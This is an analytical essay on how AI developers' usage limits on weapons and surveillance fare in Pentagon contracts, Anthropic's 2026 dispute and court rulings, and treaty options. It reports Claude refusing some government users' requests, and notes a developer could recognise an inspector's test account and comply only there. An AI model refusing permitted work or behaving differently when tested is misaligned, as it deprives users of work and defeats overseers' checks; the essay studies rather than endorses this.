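In a hypothetical case, a developer runs its model for a defence agency on a classified cloud network. Their standard procurement contract bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data, as OpenAI's does. One of the developer's cleared engineers notices that a team keeps submitting phone location records that seem to cover all of Denver.

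| Step | What the developer needs | Where the claim may stall |
|---|---|---|
| Find out | Whose phones these are, who ordered the work and for what purpose | The agency holds the orders, and the engineer can't discuss them with uncleared colleagues |
| Prove a breach | That the agency meant to track Americans | The agency can say that any tracking of residents was incidental |
| Complain | Preserved logs, a written explanation and an end to the project | The contracting officer works for the agency, and the developer may have to keep the service running |
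| Appeal | A ruling that the agency broke the contract and that the developer may leave | The tribunal generally can't order the agency to stop, and the government may refuse to release secret evidence |

Purpose is probably the hardest part of the claim to prove. The engineer has seen the records but not the secret order that explains them. A dispute over the A-12 stealth aircraft suggests what a court might do. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 1991 and blamed the manufacturers, which answered that the government had withheld information they needed to build the plane. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) that if a court can't try such a defence without exposing state secrets, it should leave both sides where they stand.

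In the Denver case, that would leave the agency with a working model and the developer with an unproven suspicion. The developer might do better to switch off the service first and make the agency sue, but a court could then find the developer itself in breach. It would be more promising for the engineer to report the matter to the agency's inspector general, who can read the secret order. But the inspector general would ask whether the surveillance was lawful, and the developer's complaint is about its contract, which forbids some surveillance that the law allows.

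### Who can hold a developer to its own policy

Sometimes a developer departs from its own policy by privately allowing a customer to do something it publicly forbids. The customer won't complain, so any complaint would have to come from someone else.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. A usage policy is an awkward basis for such a case because it consists mostly of rules for users, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies now reserve the right to make exceptions. A public statement about the company's own conduct, such as OpenAI's red line against mass domestic surveillance, would be a better basis. But the FTC is part of the same federal government as the Pentagon, so it seems very unlikely to punish a company for allowing the military too much.

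State authorities are more independent. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2024 case under California's unfair competition law against the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The case was not against the models' developers. A 2025 California law comes closer to requiring developers to keep their promises. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. But a usage policy is separate from that framework, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

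Investors can sue over false statements about the policy, but they would have to show that the policy mattered to the value of their shares and that they lost money when the truth came out. They may have no such loss, because news of a secret military contract might just as easily raise the share price.

Staff have tried hardest to hold companies to their policies, as at Google, but a published policy doesn't normally give employees a right to enforce it, so their power comes from the threat to leave or embarrass the company. That would change if Google wrote a right to refuse work on moral grounds into its contracts with DeepMind's British staff, who asked for one in May.

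The people harmed by a forbidden use have the most at stake but the weakest legal position. They didn't sign the developer's terms, so a court would let them enforce those terms only if the developer and its customer had meant to give them that right. They could sue for negligence and use the policy as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. But American courts often dismiss claims against contractors over combat, and the Supreme Court has protected suppliers that built equipment to the government's specifications. The families of the children killed in Minab would also have to show that Claude helped select the school, and the records that could settle the question belong to the Pentagon.

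No agency, investor or victim is publicly known to have sued a developer for allowing a military use that its own policy forbade.

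## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the court rulings

A developer that doubts it could detect or prove a breach can refuse to sell without the clause it wants. Anthropic did this with the Pentagon in February 2026, and the government responded by trying to exclude the company from all federal work. A federal trial court in California found that response unlawful in August, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different statute.

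### From the first talks to the March designations

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both had always applied to the department's work. The department had not treated them as a danger, and it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

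Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, traded emails and draft clauses from December 4 to March 4. Secretary Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract left them less room to compromise. The dispute also became public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and weapons in democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth as rejecting models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

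When Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or might invoke the Defense Production Act. On February 26, Amodei said in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

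At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, that would have barred a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

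Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

Michael dated his four-page risk memorandum March 2, the first business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Anthropic received two letters on March 4, one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the other under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

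On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, or by early September. The removal was apparently unfinished in late August, when the California court still referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use".

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that Claude could not reliably control weapons. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes what this might involve: Claude would classify an object as a military target, decide that the conditions for attack were met and launch the strike. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not do this safely, given the consequences of a mistake. He said Anthropic based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and was "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations.

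A manufacturer's warning about its own product deserves weight, especially when it costs the manufacturer a sale. But the department also tests each model before deploying it, so it could reply that its own tests would catch these failures. The argument should also weaken as models improve, and it would not justify keeping the limit once a model is reliable enough.

The argument about surveillance, by contrast, gets stronger as models improve. Anthropic said AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". An agency could already lawfully buy data on the movements of a million people, but it needed analysts to interpret the data and never had enough of them to follow everyone. A capable model removes that limit without any change in the law. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

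Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. This is the best answer to the charge that Anthropic was holding the military hostage, because a company that wanted to control operations would have little reason to help its customer leave.

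### The government's reasons

The government's main argument was about who controls the use of force. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said unelected technology executives would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Unlike Amodei, a president who misuses surveillance or autonomous weapons can be voted out of office.

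The Pentagon also feared depending on a supplier that shapes how the model behaves. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had stopped the model "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. The episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was soon resolved, but it showed that Claude could refuse a government user's request without any official having chosen that refusal.

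Michael's memorandum added that the talks themselves had raised the risk. He said Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. He also cited the Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

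The phone call gives the government its most concrete example. The California court read it as an offer to loosen the limits case by case, which is probably how Anthropic meant it. An officer with a few minutes to act would see it differently, because the operation would have to wait for someone at Anthropic to decide. Even without a phone call, someone has to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance, and if Anthropic decides, it has some say over operations.

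The doubts about the overseas operation have less support, because Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding. The D.C. Circuit still thought the dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Anthropic's refusal could stop the Pentagon from using Claude for a purpose, but not from using another company's model for it. The fewer alternatives the Pentagon has, the closer a refusal comes to a veto. At the start of 2026, the department's classified networks had no other frontier model, so a refusal could have blocked a use there for months. By May the department had several other suppliers. Hegseth weakened his own complaint on February 24 when he told Amodei he had many other vendors to choose from.

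A supplier has the strongest case for setting limits when they reflect what its product can do. A maker of helicopter engines, for example, can state the temperatures at which they fail without being accused of vetoing air operations. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare partly reflected what its models could do. Its limit on surveillance was mostly a judgement about what a democracy should permit, so the government's argument for elected control is strongest there. If Congress has left a gap in surveillance law, a company executive's conscience is a poor substitute for a statute, because the executive can change his mind and the next supplier may disagree with him.

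But control by elected officials doesn't oblige a private company to take part in everything the law allows. Congress can compel production for national defence, and it has set conditions on that power. When those conditions aren't met, companies turn down lawful work for many reasons, including moral ones. The Pentagon was equally free to turn down Anthropic's terms, and the company never disputed that.

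The government had one practical reason to do more than stop buying Claude. Defence contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, so ending the department's own arrangements would not have removed the model from its systems. That could justify an order covering subcontractors on military work, but not a ban at the housing finance regulator or a rule about whom contractors deal with in their private business.

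### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in California on March 9 over the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252. Judge Rita Lin suspended all three on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

Lin first considered the free speech claim. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government would then lose unless it could show that it would have done the same anyway. The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, reasoning that the limits on military AI are a matter of great public concern.

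The evidence of motive came largely from the government's own words. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk from before the dispute became public. The government also said it would still fear a secretly altered future model, whatever the terms of the contract. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

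On due process, Lin held that Anthropic had lost its good name and its right to compete for federal work. The government therefore had to give it notice and a chance to respond before acting, unless there was real urgency, and she found none. She thought a hearing could have corrected the central error in Michael's memorandum, the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Michael repeated that claim in a declaration on March 17 but dropped it from his next one a week later.

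Lin then considered section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military systems from tampering. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, not at an openly stated contract position. The department had also skipped required steps. It told Congress that less intrusive measures would not suffice, without discussing any. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it used one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

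The judge also found signs that national security was a pretext, including Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act and Michael's email about a nearly finished deal. The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. It also conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken no final action. Her order does not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and she wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

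### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Anthropic's challenge to the second designation went straight to the D.C. Circuit, as required by section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal technology purchases. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, but agreed that a quick decision was needed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. The fifteen included one from OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity.

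On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. They began with the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which covers "any person" and does not mention an adversary. The definition includes sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions and extracting data, as well as acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function.

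The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading the department risks being denied a function it needs. Anthropic argued that it has no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes in training.

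One argument for this reading is that Congress put "maliciously" before one item on the list but not before "manipulate". The counterargument is that if innocent changes already count as manipulation, Congress had no need to mention malicious ones. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

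The law also requires the department to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority thought Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. It also accepted the department's late notice. The department sent a fuller explanation on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3, so the majority saw no sign that an earlier hearing would have helped.

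That last step is open to doubt because, by June, Hegseth was defending in two courts a decision he had publicly called final. Someone in that position is harder to persuade than a person who has not yet decided.

On free speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department signed an agreement with it in 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

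### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress did not mean the statute to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

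Henderson also warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not need to decide the free speech claim because she found that the statute didn't authorise the exclusion. The case summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) wrongly says she thought Anthropic met the definition of a supply chain risk, when she thought it did not.

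The majority's test supports her warning. Every language model developer trains its model to refuse some requests, and so "manipulates" its product in the majority's sense. OpenAI fits the definition better than Anthropic did, since its classifiers can block the Pentagon's requests as they happen. The difference between the two companies was that OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" term. The department must still find an exclusion necessary for national security, but the majority gave it wide latitude in deciding that.

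### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different government actions under different laws. Federal trial courts in California can't hear a challenge to a designation under section 4713, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the designation under section 3252. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

| Question | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
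|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether Anthropic fits | No: it stated its limits openly | Yes: motive doesn't matter |
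| Less intrusive measures | The department never seriously considered any | The secretary could choose a clean break |
| Notice | Due before the government acted | Later notice was enough |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its speech | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and orders set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The rulings differ on what counts as a supply chain risk because they apply different statutes. They also differ on motive, which the statutes don't explain, since Hegseth signed both designations on the same day after the same dispute. The timing doesn't show whether he was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's February 26 statement was both.

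Hegseth's threat supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because he made it two days before that statement and demanded that Anthropic accept the contract term, not that it stay silent. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's view, because it lists the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the higher risk. Hegseth may well have excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain because of the contract and tried to cut it off from everyone else because of the publicity. Anthropic's refusal to sell on the Pentagon's terms is a poor explanation for a ban at agencies that had no part in the negotiation.

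### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court (en banc). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that it conflicts with the court's own precedents. Anthropic may benefit from an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit faulted the Pentagon for labelling the Chinese company Hesai a military company without first hearing its side. The government can reply that section 4713 expressly allows late notice in urgent cases.

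The petition was apparently still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are a small sample, and courts grant few such petitions.

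In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No appeal from her August judgment is publicly known. For now, Anthropic is still excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies, the same position MeriTalk described in April.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic gave the only detailed estimate of the losses. It told the California court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Its own agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, so nearly all of the threatened loss was business with other customers.

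Anthropic suffered some damage before the injunction. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept rising and that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin gave this little weight because most of that growth came after she had blocked the measures.

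Neither side's figures measure what the surviving exclusion costs. It is narrower than the measures on which Anthropic based its forecast, because it lets contractors use Claude in unrelated work. But cautious contractors may stop using Claude there too. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome listed dropping Anthropic's products entirely among the options contractors should assess. A contractor that uses Claude across its business may find this easier than proving that none of its military work depends on Claude.

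The dispute also hurt the Pentagon, which had to replace a model that its secretary admired and its staff had praised, around the time of the war with Iran. But the NSA, which is part of the department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

### What other suppliers can learn from it

Anthropic's refusal kept the Pentagon from getting new terms for Claude, but the military could still get frontier AI without Anthropic's limits. OpenAI announced its own agreement within a day of the deadline, and others followed. A supplier that refuses avoids taking part in a use it objects to, but it prevents that use only if its competitors also refuse or the government needs that particular model.

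The rulings protect a supplier's public statements more than its refusal of contract terms. Both courts agreed that public advocacy on AI safety is protected speech. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can exclude a company for rejecting a term the Pentagon considers essential, even if the company refuses politely and in private. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, warns that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and adds to contractors' uncertainty. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 adds to the pressure on companies that repeatedly object.

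A supplier that relies on a purely contractual limit like Anthropic's cannot see or stop a breach, but enforcing the limit through training or classifiers gives the government more evidence that the supplier can "manipulate" the product. Henderson's reading would remove this problem because open and agreed safeguards would not count as manipulation.

A supplier can still reduce the risk by settling its limits before the customer depends on the model and defining them precisely enough that an officer can apply them without asking the supplier. If it allows exceptions, it can let a named government official grant them and keep a record for later review. That would remove the need for the phone call that alarmed Michael, though the supplier would have to trust the official. These measures would not have satisfied Hegseth, who wanted no limits beyond the law.

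Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms because most of its revenue came from elsewhere and it could pay for lawsuits in two courts. A start-up that sells mainly to the military could lose its business before a judge heard its case. Even Anthropic, which won a ruling in California, remains shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain nine months after it refused.

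## Whether company terms could support treaty obligations

Anthropic's refusal bound nobody else, so the Pentagon bought frontier models from its competitors. An agreement between states could bind every supplier in the countries that joined, as well as those countries' armed forces. Usage policies already contain rules on weapons and surveillance, so negotiators could start from those rules. But the policies lack most of what makes a treaty work, and that matters much more for limits on states than for limits on the public.

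### What a treaty has and a usage policy lacks

The contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon creates duties only between a company and its customer, under American law, whereas a treaty binds states to one another. If the Pentagon broke the contract's limit on autonomous weapons, no other government could complain of a breach, because the United States made no promise to other governments in the contract.

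A treaty also gives its members a shared definition of what it bans, whereas each developer writes its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as farming or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that use. An inspector can therefore ask why a small dye factory needs 50 tonnes of a nerve gas ingredient. Inspectors couldn't infer a language model's purpose in this way, because the same copy can do everyday civilian tasks and draft a list of targets.

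Companies can change their terms more easily than states can change a treaty. A developer can post a new policy or agree to a private exception. A state can't amend the Chemical Weapons Convention on its own, and if it wants to leave, it must give 90 days' notice and tell the other members and the UN Security Council what extraordinary events justify its decision.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors, who visit declared chemical plants. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site at short notice, though by 2021 none had taken place. A developer can inspect its own service, but it sees little or nothing of what a customer does on a classified network.

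Finally, a treaty can provide a remedy. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. That penalty was mild, but members can also refer serious cases to the Security Council. A developer can end a customer's contract, but the customer may still have a working copy of the model.

Some treaties lack one or more of these features. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a protocol that would have added verification. The companies feared losing trade secrets. AI developers could object on the same grounds, since an inspector with access to a model's weights could see the company's most valuable asset.

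### A duty to deny everyone help with CBRN weapons

States could agree to require their developers to deny all users help with CBRN weapons. A developer would then use its policy, trained refusals and classifiers to comply with national law.

The Security Council set a close precedent in 2004 with Resolution 1540, after the discovery that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The resolution binds all UN members to make it illegal for anyone acting without a state's lawful authority to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw assistance with any of these acts. States must also control related materials, equipment and technology.

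A government could argue that the resolution already covers a model that explains how to make nerve gas. But criminal laws on assistance usually punish people who help knowingly, and a developer whose classifier misses a request doesn't know it has helped, so a new agreement would need to add a duty to take precautions. It would also have to cover radiological weapons, which developers ban but the resolution leaves out.

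The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for private conduct. Members must forbid people and companies on their territory from doing anything the convention forbids states from doing, and must apply their criminal law to their nationals abroad. Many members were slow to pass these laws, and in 2003 the convention's governing body adopted an action plan to speed up the process. Delays would do more damage with AI, because a user in a strict country can send requests to a developer in a lax one.

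National laws that copy a treaty's broad wording can also be applied too broadly. American prosecutors used the law that implements the convention against a woman who had spread chemicals on a rival's door handle. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime. Legislators who borrowed wording from usage policies would face the same risk. Anthropic can choose not to enforce its explosives clause against a quarrying company that technically breaks it, but if the clause were a criminal law, the quarrying company could be prosecuted.

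This design satisfies most of the requirements for a treaty. The state owes the duty, and a developer that weakened its safeguards would break the law. The developers' CBRN clauses are already similar enough for negotiators to draft a common list from them. Regulators could fine a developer that failed to comply, and other treaty members could press a government that failed to regulate.

Compliance would also be fairly easy to check, because the rule is the same for every ordinary customer. An inspector could open an account with a foreign developer, submit a standard set of dangerous requests and record the answers, without seeing anyone else's conversations. However, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a dishonest developer might recognise the inspector's account and follow the rule only for that account, and that tests of public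 products do not cover models in private use.

States could not deny this help to everyone, because vaccine researchers need some of it and the recognised nuclear powers would not give up AI in their own weapons laboratories. Each government would therefore want to exempt institutions of its choice, and other governments would worry about what those institutions were doing. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by letting each member hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. An AI agreement could at least require states to declare which institutions had exempt access.

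Open-weight models are the largest gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of governing models in use and found that fine-tuning, or further training, removes the safeguards inside a model, though controls on the surrounding platform can survive. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no such platform, so the duty would have to apply before release. A developer could train away the model's refusals, test it, and withhold the weights if it gave dangerous help. That would put a heavier burden on countries whose leading developers release their weights, and China would probably be among the first to object.

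The European Union already has part of this design. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice counts CBRN weapons among those risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Ansari objects that such thresholds ignore the computing a model uses when it runs, although extra computing then can make a smaller model more capable.

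### A limit on the state's own forces

A more ambitious agreement would limit what armies do with AI. For example, two rival states could each promise to buy frontier models only under contracts that forbid autonomous weapons and let the supplier suspend service after a breach. The companies' clauses would then help enforce the agreement between the two governments.

Governments faced a related problem with private military companies. In 2007, guards from the American firm Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. The next year, 17 states, including the United States, China and Iraq, endorsed the Montreux Document, developed by Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It restates existing law and adds about 70 good practices. Under the document, states keep their legal obligations when they hire contractors and should require them by contract to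 respect the law of war. The document is not legally binding.

In 2010 security companies adopted an International Code of Conduct, promising to limit their use of force and respect human rights. Since 2013 an association of companies, governments and civil society groups has certified members, monitored them and handled complaints. Its strongest penalty is expulsion, which can be costly because some governments hire only members. Switzerland has written adherence to the code into its law on private security companies.

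These arrangements depend on the customer's power over the supplier. A government can require a security company to follow the code because the company wants its money. An AI developer that tries to restrict a government is the supplier, so it has much less power unless the government has nowhere else to buy. The code is therefore a better model for governments that want to hold AI suppliers to a standard than for suppliers that want to restrain governments.

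The Montreux Document's rule on responsibility still carries over to AI models. A ministry that uses a model to choose targets remains responsible for the resulting attacks, whatever the supplier's contract allows or forbids.

| Precedent | Who is bound | Who can change it | How anyone checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | The Security Council | States report to a committee, which has no inspectors | Pressure, or further Security Council action |
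| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 member states | The members, under its amendment rules | Declarations and inspections | Loss of rights; referral to the UN |
| Montreux Document | Nobody, beyond existing law | The participating states | No inspection system | No penalty of its own |
| Security companies' code | Member companies | The association's members | Certification, monitoring and complaints | Suspension or expulsion, and possibly lost contracts |

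### How a state could remove its own limit

A state that had agreed to accept supplier clauses could escape them without leaving the treaty. It could persuade its supplier to grant an exception, or switch to a more accommodating supplier. It could also run an open-weight model or train its own, neither of which involves a supplier's contract. And it could punish a supplier that tried to enforce the clause, as Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts suggests.

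Negotiators could close some of these routes by having the state itself promise not to use AI in the forbidden way, whatever the source of the model. The supplier's clause would then be only one way to keep that promise, and there would be much less reason to base the treaty on company terms.

A rival would still have to believe a treaty promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is "tying hands", which means making a promise in a way that would hurt the government if it broke it. For example, a leader might commit publicly, so that voters and allies would object if the country went back on its word. A published contract clause could add to this pressure, because a supplier might publicly quit if the government violated it.

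Patell and Guest doubt that political penalties would be enough to make leaders keep such promises. American voters may not punish a president who breaks a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gains from it. A government's intentions can also change with its leaders, so a sincere promise may not reassure a rival for long. These doubts are strongest in the extreme case Patell and Guest study, in which one country gains overwhelming power. A country would gain less by breaking a narrow limit on target selection, so its promise to respect that limit would be easier to believe.

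Reciprocity could further discourage violations, since each side would know that the other might drop its own limits in response. The general law of treaties allows a member to suspend a treaty after a serious breach by another, but it does not allow suspension of the rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people. Negotiators would therefore have to choose between writing a limit on autonomous weapons as arms control, which would carry the threat of suspension, and writing it as humanitarian law, which would continue to protect civilians after one side had cheated. In either case, a state has to detect a violation before it can respond.

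### What Congress could write into law

Legislation would bind the US government more firmly than a contract, because the Pentagon couldn't waive it by agreement with a supplier. In an April paper, the Congressional Research Service set out several options for Congress. It could turn the requirements of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, into law, refuse to fund autonomous weapons or particular military uses of AI models, or require more notifications from the Pentagon.

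So far Congress has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must report changes to the directive within 30 days, and the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 also requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports will help congressional committees find out what the department has approved, but they don't forbid anything.

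Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. Two matching bills from 2023, S. 1394 and H.R. 2894, would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but neither became law. The Congressional Research Service lists S. 4113, from the current Congress, among the bills related to the department's use of AI.

A statute would affect every supplier at once because of the "any lawful use" term. If Congress banned the bulk analysis of Americans' purchased location data, every contract with the term would exclude that use without amendment. Companies that gave up their own limits would in effect get one back. This gives some support to the Pentagon's argument that the limits should come from elected lawmakers, provided that Congress passes them.

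Congress could also protect suppliers that negotiate limits, for example by stating that an openly agreed safeguard is not a supply chain risk. That would make it harder to punish a supplier for such a clause, without requiring the Pentagon to accept the clause.

American legislation alone would not bind another country, and Congress could repeal it. A ban on funding may lapse if it appears only in an annual spending law. But domestic law could make a later treaty more credible, because a president who wanted to break the treaty would have to persuade Congress to change the law or else violate it.

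### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol banned blinding lasers in 1995, before they came into wide use. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings on what an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons might contain.

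The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon would still count if a person had set the parameters for its targets, such as any warship in a given area.

The draft would have banned a weapon if its user couldn't anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law of war requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly through limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair presented further changes in January.

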